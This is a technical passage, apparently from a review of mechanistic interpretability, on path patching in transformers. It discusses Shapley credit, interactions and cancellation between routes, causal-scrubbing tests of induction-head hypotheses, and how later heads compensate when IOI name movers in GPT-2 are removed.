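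$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Liu and colleagues describe the Shapley value as the average of a path's effect over all contexts, meaning all combinations of inputs on the other paths. This is correct only if the average uses the weights in the Shapley formula. In the three-route AND network, each route has an effect in only one of its four contexts, so an unweighted average gives each route 1/4, for a total of 3/4. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and sum to 1.

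Computing exact Shapley values requires a run for every subset of paths, or more than a million runs per prompt pair for 20 paths. The gradient-based path score of Liu and colleagues gives the same values in the toy network without enumerating the subsets.

Averaging also discards information about how the routes combine. In both the AND and the OR network with two routes, each route has a Shapley value of 1/2. The noising and denoising effects differ between the two networks, so I would report both effects, even alongside Shapley values. Daniel and colleagues similarly recommend reporting how much the versions of an effect vary around their average. They know of no intuitive interpretation of the average for two or more mediators.

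Two other approaches change what receives credit. *Shapley Flow* (2020) assigns credit to edges instead of paths. It switches edges in depth-first order, so that when a node's value changes, its outgoing edges are updated together. This rule makes the credits consistent at every boundary between the inputs and the output. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) lists interactions as separate terms, which gives nine components for two mediators in sequence.

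### When routes do not interact

The size of an interaction depends on how far the two routes move and on how curved the function after them is. Let $z'$ be the residual stream at the point where component $M$ writes to it, on the corrupted prompt. Switching to the clean prompt changes $M$'s contribution by $\delta_M$ and the contribution of everything that bypasses $M$ by $\delta_B$. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the stream at this point into the outcome, and define

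$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B).$$

The four runs in the interaction formula are $g(1,1)$, $g(1,0)$, $g(0,1)$ and $g(0,0)$, the corners of a parallelogram $P$ in the space of residual states. If $\Psi$ is twice continuously differentiable, applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction gives

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

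where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over $P$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the bound

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z \in P}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert.$$

The last factor is the largest curvature of $\Psi$ in any direction within the parallelogram. The formula applies to networks like GPT-2 because softmax, layer normalisation and GPT-2's activation function are smooth. For networks with kinked activation functions such as ReLU, the formula does not apply, but the four-run definition of the interaction still does.

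The interaction is zero if either route carries the same signal on both prompts, because then $\delta_M$ or $\delta_B$ is zero. It is also zero if $\Psi$ is additively separable on the parallelogram, meaning $g(s,t)$ is a function of $s$ plus a function of $t$. An affine function (a linear map plus a constant) always satisfies this condition. The step from the final residual state to the logits is affine if the normalisation scale is frozen.

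Path effects can add up even when the function is nonlinear. Take $\Psi = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, starting from zero. If $M$ moves only $z_1$, by 3, and the bypass moves only $z_2$, by 2, the interaction is 13 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 0. The curvature is 2, so the bound allows an interaction of up to 12. If both routes move $z_1$ by those same amounts, the interaction is 25 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 12. The bound limits the size of the interaction, but a high bound doesn't show that the routes interact.

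Similar prompts tend to produce small changes $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$, and so small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why Vig and colleagues had found nearly equal noising and denoising effects when they changed only one pronoun, from "she" to "he". With less similar prompts, the interaction can be almost as large as the denoising effect, as it is for one name mover in GPT-2 small.

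Path effects often do add up in artificial test models. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use its models to check whether a search finds the right circuit. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 Tracr programs, every interaction was below 0.00001. A method can therefore do well on such models without having to handle interactions.

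### Patching a complete cut

However strongly the routes interact, patching all of them together gives exactly the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define a cut as a set of internal states that determines the output, given whatever the two runs share. They identify two kinds of complete cut in a transformer:

- the residual states at every position after one layer, if the two prompts have the same length and line up, and later blocks read only these states;
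- the final residual state at the last position.

If a researcher replaces every state in a complete cut with its value from the counterfactual run, everything after the cut computes what it computed in that run. The output is therefore the counterfactual output, and the change in output is the total effect, whether or not the model is linear.

The IOI heads satisfy the same condition. The two prompts in a pair end with the same token, so if every head takes its counterfactual output and the MLPs recompute, the residual stream at END takes its counterfactual value. The loss of 3.68 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured when they patched all 144 heads must therefore be the total effect of switching the prompt.

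We can use the identity to check an experiment's code. If the effect of patching a complete cut differs from the total effect by more than rounding error, the patching procedure contains a mistake.

Patching part of a cut can have a larger effect than patching all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on a sentiment task in which two versions of a movie review differ in an adjective and a verb. In Pythia-410m, patching the states at these two words gave 120.3% of the total effect in layer 14 and 121.7% in layer 15. Patching every position in a layer, which is the whole cut, must give 100%, so patching the other positions in addition to these two lowers the layer 14 effect by 20.3 points. Of the seven models compared, only Pythia-410m exceeded 100%.

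### Interaction and cancellation

The effect along one route can exceed the total effect even if the routes do not interact, because another route may have an effect of the opposite sign. This is cancellation, as with the two routes from the birth-control pill to thrombosis. The table compares cancellation with interaction in two networks that both have a total effect of zero.

| Output | Noising effects of $A$ and $B$ | Denoising effects of $A$ and $B$ | Interaction |
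|---|---|---|---|
| $A - B$ | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| $A + B - 2AB$ | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | −2 |

In the network $A - B$, each route has a fixed effect, which either noising or denoising reveals. In the other network, each route raises the output when the other is off and lowers it when the other is on, so neither route has a single effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an epidemiological example of such a reversal, in which alcohol consumption increased *H. pylori* infection in younger people but reduced it in older adults.

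The Pythia result fits either explanation. If the remaining positions also have an effect of −20.3 points when patched alone, the two parts cancel without interacting. Any other value would mean they interact.

Tanyel and Ayvaz use a linear example to show that cancellation can also occur within a single state. Suppose the state changes by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of its two coordinates. Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Copying only its component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises the output by 1.207, and copying only the perpendicular component lowers it by 0.207, so the two effects sum to exactly 1.

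The same effect can look like cancellation or interaction, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network. In the toy network, corrupting $a$ on both of its paths leaves the output at 1. If we treat $a$ and $b$ as two routes, they form an OR gate, and $b$ alone keeps the output at 1. If we separate the paths of $a$ while $b$ stays at 1, the direct path contributes 1 and the path through $c$ contributes −1, so they cancel.

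Liu and colleagues measured cancellation in small networks that classify handwritten digits. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they summed the absolute values of its contributions, as measured by their path score, and divided the sum by the absolute value of its net contribution. A ratio of 1 means no cancellation. The ratio was about three times as large when they split a neuron's influence into 16,384 paths as when they split it into 128 edges. They found the same pattern in networks trained from three random seeds.

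The ratio could not have fallen, because each edge's contribution is the sum of its paths' contributions, and splitting a number into parts never reduces the total absolute value. But the size of the increase shows that many edges with a small net effect contain strong paths of opposite sign. A bundle with little or no measurable effect in a path patching experiment may also contain such paths, like the key and value routes from heads 0.1 and 3.0 in the IOI circuit.

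## Testing many paths at once

Because paths can overlap or cancel, measuring them one by one does not show whether a given set of paths accounts for a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test the whole set in a single patched run. The researcher names the paths hypothesised to matter, called the important paths, and sends the counterfactual input along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. A large change therefore counts against the hypothesis, whereas in the IOI sweeps it meant that Wang and colleagues had found a relevant head.

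### From a network to a list of paths

A hypothesis has four parts: a computational graph, a set of important paths, a distribution $D$ of prompt pairs, and a measure $\delta$ of how much two outputs differ. $\delta$ can be the absolute difference for single numbers or the KL divergence for probability distributions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each path its own input using Treeify, their name for the copying procedure described in the first section. The idea comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a more general method that also tests claims about what each component computes.

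Write $G$ for the original network and $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ for the copied network with the reference input on the important paths and the counterfactual input on the rest. The average unexplained effect of a hypothesis $H$ is

$$\text{AUE}(H) = E_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this quantity to its value under a baseline hypothesis, usually that no paths matter. The table shows this calculation for the two-layer network from the first section, in which $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ multiplies its input by 5, and the input changes from 1 to 2.

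| Paths claimed to be unimportant | Patched output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| only $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ | 28 | 10 | 44% |
| both paths through $f_1$ | 33 | 15 | 17% |
| all four | 36 | 18 | 0% |

By selecting paths, a researcher can claim that $f_1$ matters but does not use the output of $f_0$. A researcher who could select only nodes would have to treat $f_1$ as wholly important or wholly unimportant.

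If the output is a single number and $\delta$ is the absolute difference, the unexplained effect for one prompt pair is the absolute value of Pearl's path-specific effect along the unimportant paths. The AUE averages these absolute values, so it can be large even if the average path-specific effect is zero.

### Induction in a two-layer model

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads, like those in the IOI circuit, and head 0.0 mostly attends to the previous token. Suppose the text has the form A B … A, with B at position $j$ and the second A at position $i$. On the standard account, the induction head at $i$ uses the output of head 0.0 to attend to B, then copies B.

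The test data were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training. The output was the model's loss on each next token, and $\delta$ was the absolute change in that loss. As a baseline, the researchers sent a different, randomly chosen text along every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. A score of 0% therefore means the hypothesis does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

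They divided the standard account into three claims, one for each input of the induction heads:

- Direct-V: the values at $j$ depend only on the token there, which reaches the head without passing through any first-layer head.
- Direct-Q: the queries at $i$ depend only on the token there, by the same direct route.
- PTH-K: the keys at $j$ depend only on the output of head 0.0, which may read any token up to $j$.

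Direct-V explained 64.1%, Direct-Q 48.7% and PTH-K 53.3%. When the researchers imposed all three restrictions at once, the proportion explained was only 28.2%.

The separate claims leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained, which add up to 133.9%, while the joint claim leaves 71.8%. It would be tempting to put the gap down to interaction between the routes, but the metric doesn't allow this. Suppose that on some token the three patches change the loss by $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that together they change it by exactly $a + b + c$. Then

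$$|a + b + c| \le |a| + |b| + |c|,$$

with a strict inequality whenever two of the changes have opposite signs. If one patch raises the loss by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, each has an unexplained effect of 0.3, but together they have none.

If the three changes were independent, normally distributed and zero on average, their joint unexplained share would be $\sqrt{35.9^2 + 51.3^2 + 46.7^2} \approx 78\%$ even with no interaction. Real changes in loss will not fit these assumptions exactly, but the result is close to the 71.8% in the experiment. Only a joint figure above 133.9% would have proved that the routes interact.

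*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), an earlier experiment on the same kind of model, used signed changes in loss. It included only positions where induction tends to help, and its claim about the keys was stricter because it let head 0.0 supply information only about the previous token. Patching the induction heads raised the average loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The value, query and key claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of this difference when tested separately, and 35% when tested together. The shares left unexplained by the separate tests sum to 80%, compared with 65% for the joint test.

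If the signed changes added up on every token, they would also add up on average, and each text had the same counterfactual partner in every test. The 15-point gap is therefore a cross-interaction. It likely arises because queries and keys jointly determine where a head attends, so once a wrong query has misdirected the head, a wrong key does less further damage.

### Refining the hypothesis

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked for the missing paths. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, where they transform the current token, and the induction heads could have learned to use this transformed copy. The positional hypotheses therefore let the token at $i$ reach the queries, and the token at $j$ reach the values, through all eight first-layer heads. They also let the token at $j-1$ reach the keys through all eight heads, but removed all earlier tokens.

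| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Positional | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Long (three-token window for queries and keys) | as above | not tested alone | not tested alone | 55.2% |
| Final (extra key paths for head 1.5) | as above | as above | as above | 73.5% |

The keys barely improved, which suggested that tokens before $j-1$ also matter. An induction head may match more than one preceding token, and the long hypothesis allows for this.

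To find what was still missing, the researchers kept one text fixed, sampled many counterfactual texts, and recorded the signed change in loss at every token. In an article about a musician, when "Newport" appeared for the second time, the original model predicted "Folk", which had followed it the first time. The actual next word was "Jazz", so the patched model, which was worse at induction, had a lower loss there. But the patched model did worse on names that had already appeared, whatever word came before them.

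From this they inferred that head 1.5 also follows a simpler rule, which they call parroting: a token that has already appeared is likely to appear again. The long hypothesis left 24% of the baseline effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on repeated uncommon tokens. Letting the token at $j$ reach the keys of head 1.5 raised the overall score to 73.5%.

The "Newport" example also shows why they prefer absolute differences. In a signed average, the gain on "Jazz" would offset a loss elsewhere, making the hypothesis look better than it is. Signed averages are still useful for cancelling out a general preference, such as one for common animal names, when half the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger and half ask which is smaller. This leaves the paths that carry facts about size. Absolute differences can also mislead when the model is usually right and confident, because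 the counterfactual text then produces such a high loss that even a poor hypothesis explains nearly 100% of the effect.

The IOI circuit also scores lower when tested as a set of paths than as a set of nodes. Variengien gave the circuit's paths the correct prompt and every other path a prompt with random names. The model kept 50% of its logit difference when all routes through MLPs were allowed, and 22% with a stricter set of paths. In the original paper, it kept 87% when every head outside the circuit was replaced with its average. Variengien attributes the drop partly to the use of activations from another prompt, which do more damage than averages, and partly to the node test, which lets signals travel between circuit heads by routes missing from the circuit diagram. The name movers, for example, could still receive the induction heads' correct output directly.

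The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Variengien still thinks that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for the task, but that many other paths matter too. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of *Causal Scrubbing*, was harsher in a later comment on Redwood Research's post, calling its negative results the main contribution and writing that they led the team to abandon interpretability within months.

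### One counterfactual input for all unimportant paths

When several paths are unimportant, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give them all the same counterfactual input. Suppose the output is $Y = x + f_0(x)$ and, on the texts under study, $f_0(x) = -x$. The two paths always cancel, so $Y$ is always 0. With a reference input of 3 and a counterfactual input of 7:

- patching only the direct path gives 7 − 3 = 4;
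- patching only the path through $f_0$ gives 3 − 7 = −4;
- patching both with 7 gives 7 − 7 = 0;
- patching the direct path with 7 and the other with 5 gives 7 − 5 = 2.

Each path fails the test alone, but the pair passes if both carry the same input, because their effects cancel. This could happen in a real network if a layer learned to erase information that later layers do not need. The pair is unimportant only on inputs where the effects cancel, so it may matter on other text.

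Using the same counterfactual input for every path also makes the result independent of how the researcher draws the graph. If an unimportant node is split into parts that sum to the original, the parts should be unimportant as a group, and only a shared input guarantees this. A shared input also keeps averages realistic. If three components compute the same function $f$ and a later node takes their mean, a shared input gives that node $f(x_c)$, a value it would receive in an ordinary run, while three different inputs give it a mean that may never occur. Sharing the input also saves computation, because the software needs to compute $f_0(x_c)$ only once.

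Causal scrubbing instead draws one random input for all the unimportant inputs of a given node, but separate ones for different nodes. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* treats both choices as reasonable tests of slightly different claims, because independent sampling also assumes that correlations between the unimportant parts do not matter. One causal scrubbing test, on a model that checks whether brackets balance, combined up to 51 inputs in a single run, whereas path patching always combines two. Independent sampling can also make a hypothesis look better than it is, because correlated errors partly average out when they are drawn separately.

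### Activations that no prompt produces

Even with only two inputs, a patched run creates internal states that neither prompt would produce. In the two-layer network, $f_1$ may receive $f_0(x_c) + x_r$, and there may be no single prompt that gives it this sum.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily combining parts of ordinary states can produce an unusual one. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough such patches, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found unusual states in language models under three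 common kinds of intervention. Path patching, which was not one of the three, mixes contributions from two runs in a similar way.

An unusual state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, the layer's output stays the same. But a patch can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network inactive in ordinary runs. In their example, one hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit outputs 0 on every ordinary state of both classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, on which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now answers A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that never contributes to that answer in ordinary runs.

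The same problem can make a path hypothesis fail. Suppose two routes, $A$ and $B$, always carry the same value, and the output is $A + \text{ReLU}(A - B)$. In every ordinary run the second term is zero, so the output is $A$. If a researcher claims that $B$ is unimportant and patches its value from 1 to 0, the output rises from 1 to 2. The test rejects the claim because of a unit that responds only to a mismatch between the two routes.

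One reply is that activations from a real prompt are at least more natural than the alternatives. Redwood Research argues that a component should be called unimportant if its output carries no relevant information about the current input, not if the network could do without it. Patching from another input tests for this directly, because the component's output stays within its usual range.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared this with adding noise in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. The rate stayed at 88.1% when all the heads received a different number, but fell to 26.9% when they received a noisy version of the original, because the noise destroyed the information that the token was a number. The researchers concede that nobody can say which method better represents the true mechanism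 without knowing what that mechanism is.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for hidden pathways in ordinary language models. They reran interventions that had successfully changed a model's answer, this time keeping later MLP neurons within their range in normal runs with that answer. If most of the effect disappeared, the intervention had depended on abnormal activity. This happened in at most 0.8% of successes for standard interventions in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models, including some on the IOI task.

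This result is reassuring about individual neurons but gives little evidence about unusual combinations of them. Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in the models to test how many their check would detect. It detected 80–94% of the cases where single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The second kind of case is the greater concern for path patching, which mixes signals that are each normal. Their experiments replaced or shifted states at a single point in the network and did not patch separate paths.

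How much this matters depends on the claim. A path-specific effect is by definition the result of mixing two inputs, so its value is correct even if the mixture never occurs naturally. However, that value may not describe what the network does on ordinary text. Liu and Chen likewise note that abnormal activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that some part of the network is sufficient to control the output.

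### Sufficiency and completeness

A hypothesis can pass the test and still omit components that do the same job as the ones it includes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. With five voters, a hypothesis that includes any three has an AUE of zero, because those three outvote the other two whatever inputs they receive. Ten different trios pass, and so does the full set of five. Researchers usually prefer the hypothesis with fewer paths, so they would choose an incomplete one.

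The votes need not be identical or all-or-nothing. Suppose five components each add 2 to a score when they favour an answer and subtract 2 when they oppose it, and a sigmoid converts the score to a probability. With all five in favour, the probability is 0.99995. If a hypothesis includes only four and the fifth opposes them, the probability is still 0.998. The unexplained effect is so small that the fifth component looks irrelevant, although it contributes as much to the score as any other.

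The OR gates in the previous section have the same property, so a search that rewards small circuits can keep just one input of each gate, as Chen and colleagues note.

A hypothesis can also pass because it omits components that work against the answer. For example, Redwood Research notes that leaving out the negative name movers makes the name movers look more effective, which can hide the absence of other helpful components. To catch this, Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. Adding the negative name movers would lower the score and expose the problem. In the voting network, however, adding a fourth voter to a trio doesn't change the score.

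To detect voters missing from the hypothesis, a researcher has to corrupt the ones it includes. Suppose it includes voters 1, 2 and 3. Corrupting voter 1 in the full network leaves four correct votes, so the output stays the same. In the patched network, voters 4 and 5 already receive the counterfactual input, so corrupting voter 1 leaves only two correct votes and the output flips.

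## When later heads compensate

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on the IOI circuit to see whether they had missed any heads that do the same job as the three name movers. They knocked out all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over p_ABC prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected given how strongly these heads act on the logits.

A component can therefore have a large direct effect and a small total effect. Path patching does not reveal this difference, because it freezes the later heads at their reference values, so they cannot respond to the change.

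### The heads that took over

Wang and colleagues repeated the head-to-logits sweep with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had barely helped before now contributed the most. Of the two negative name movers, 11.10 lowered the logit difference less than before, and 10.7 now raised it. Wang and colleagues used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit.

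Of the eight heads, four attend and write much as the name movers do, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the subject. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot have responded to the knockout, because the knocked-out heads 9.6 and 9.9 run in parallel with them and 10.0 comes later. They qualified because of the size of their effect after the knockout, not because what they write changed.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout and measured the response. On their prompts, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference dropped by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore accounts for part of the recovery. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the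 summed damage of removing each group separately, as we would expect from an OR network.

Let $h$ be the sender and $G$ the later heads, with $r$ for reference values, $c$ for counterfactual ones, and $G(h_c)$ for the later heads' response to the patched sender. The total loss then splits into two parts:

$$Y(h_r, G_r) - Y(h_c, G(h_c)) = \underbrace{\big[Y(h_r, G_r) - Y(h_c, G_r)\big]}_{\text{direct loss}} - \underbrace{\big[Y(h_c, G(h_c)) - Y(h_c, G_r)\big]}_{\text{compensation}}.$$

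Path patching from a head to the logits gives the first bracket, and activation patching gives the difference between the two brackets. In the earlier toy model with a later head $g = 4 - h$, the direct loss was 6 and the total loss was 4, so the compensation was 2. The IOI version of path patching recomputes the MLPs and the normalisation, so the direct loss already includes any compensation by those parts.

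### Erasure and backup

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two simple networks in which removing a component has no total effect. In both, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In the erasure network, $f$ is always $-x$. In the backup network, $f$ is 0 if $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. The table shows what happens when $u = 1$ and a researcher sets $x$ to 0.

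| Network | Intact output | Output with $x$ removed, $f$ frozen | Output with $x$ removed, $f$ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both networks have a direct loss of 1 and a total loss of 0, so these losses cannot be used to tell them apart. Yet $x$ produces the whole output in one network and has no net influence in the other. The IOI circuit contains both mechanisms.

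### Copy suppression

Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, is the clearest case of erasure. In an example from McDougall and colleagues, the text is "All's fair in love and", and earlier components raise the score of "love" as the next word. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" in the text and lowers that score, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

In the IOI task, the route has three steps:

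1. A name mover writes "Mary" into the residual stream at END.
2. This changes the query of 10.7, which then attends more to "Mary" earlier in the prompt.
3. Head 10.7 writes against "Mary" in the output.

Removing the name mover takes away its own support for "Mary" and also weakens the suppression. The head-to-logits experiment blocks this second route at its second step. However, weaker suppression alone could bring the effect of 10.7 no further than zero. If the head still only suppresses, the change of sign means that it now lowers the subject's score more than Mary's.

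McDougall and colleagues tested each half of the mechanism on the model's weights. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. For 95.72%, the token is the best-matching key when the query contains only the prediction of that token. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by comparing how far the output distribution moved with how far it moved when they removed the head's direct effect entirely.

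McDougall and colleagues added up the change in every later head's direct contribution after the name mover knockout and found that the two negative heads supplied 39% of the compensation. The backup heads respond in the opposite way to the negative heads, attending less to a name when the name movers copy it. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backups attend to the name and copy it. Removing the name's output direction from the backups' input made little difference to most of them, so the signal that reduces their attention is not simply the predicted name.

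The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a word, 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. On web text, the path through 11.10 accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

### Compensation in larger models

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, also compensated. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

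In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and scored the logit of the model's most likely answer. To measure a layer's direct effect, they projected its output onto the vocabulary with the normalisation scale held fixed. To measure its total effect, they replaced its output with outputs from 15 other prompts and let later layers recompute. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

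In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between a layer's direct effect and the compensation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from the MLPs.

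These experiments removed whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single heads and used general text from the models' training data. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

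Researchers have found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For some heads, later components restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. For other heads, the direct effect did not predict the total effect at all.

Part of the repair needs no later head or MLP. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after removal and nothing else responds, then

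$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the scale shrinks by enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the loss.

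Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest, normalisation compensates for around 30% of that effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough indication because they clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

Normalisation matters much less for the IOI backups. The logit difference is a small number, so rescaling it changes little. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the later components recovered about 2.36 of the 2.99 that head 9.9 contributed, and a 4% change in scale can explain only about 0.12 of that. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scales fixed during their knockouts, the documented backups kept about 80% of their gain in importance.

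Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons whose output opposes an earlier head's output, and which stop opposing it when that head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

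### Outputs that later heads erase

Erasure also misleads researchers who project a head's output onto the vocabulary instead of patching. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in layer 2 write the opposite of what head 0.2 wrote earlier. They measured how much of head 0.2's output $b$ remains in a later residual state $a$ with the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$. The ratio stays near 1 until layer 2, where the six heads remove about 91% of the output.

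They then subtracted the output of head 0.2 from the value inputs of those six heads and left the rest of the stream unchanged. This raised the ratio after the layer's attention heads to 0.91, from 0.12 in an ordinary run. The six heads therefore respond to what head 0.2 writes, rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

The projection includes contributions from head 0.2 that the later heads mostly cancel. On average, the six heads removed about 61% of its apparent effect on the gap between the model's top two predictions. In the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", 0.2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But the apparent effect was the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it did not depend on the prompt.

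Path patching would avoid this error, because a head that writes nearly the same vector on both prompts has almost no patching effect. But when the erased output differs between the prompts, the direct effect is large even if later heads remove most of the difference.

### Opposition before any removal

Recent work suggests that much of this opposition is present in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Scaling one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. The pattern emerges during pretraining, and it suggests that a direct effect may overstate a layer's lasting influence in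 many newer models. It is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the IOI results.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests whether compensation begins only when a component fails or is already present before then. It shifts the activations of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on one IOI prompt to their values on the same prompt with the names swapped, and measures each later head's contribution at every step. If a head compensated only after a failure, its contribution would stay constant until the signal had weakened enough, then change abruptly.

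For seven of the ten later heads in the circuit, the contribution to the correct answer rose almost linearly as the name movers' signal weakened. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest, backup head 11.2. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which straightened when 10.7 was varied together with the name movers. This fits the earlier finding that 11.10 depends on 10.7.

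On this evidence, the paper argues that later components were already opposing the removed component, and that removing it ends this opposition. It bases the general claim on a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 later components had a measurable slope. On that task, a slightly curved line predicted the intermediate steps better than a straight one, which supports a smooth response more than an exactly linear one.

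Gong and colleagues' figures show the backups contributing 0.57 before the knockout and more with each name mover removed, although the paper describes them as dormant heads that wake up. A gradual response fits both sets of results. "Opposition" describes head 10.7 well, since it works against the answer in the intact model. The term fits the backups less well, since as a group they already support the answer and the name movers reduce their contribution.

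Nobody has yet explained why models learn to compensate. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer corrects the remaining errors in the prediction carried by the residual stream, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. They report that the backup heads start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, which supports this idea. However, they also had the impression that later heads do not compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, which counts against it.

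### Two questions about one head

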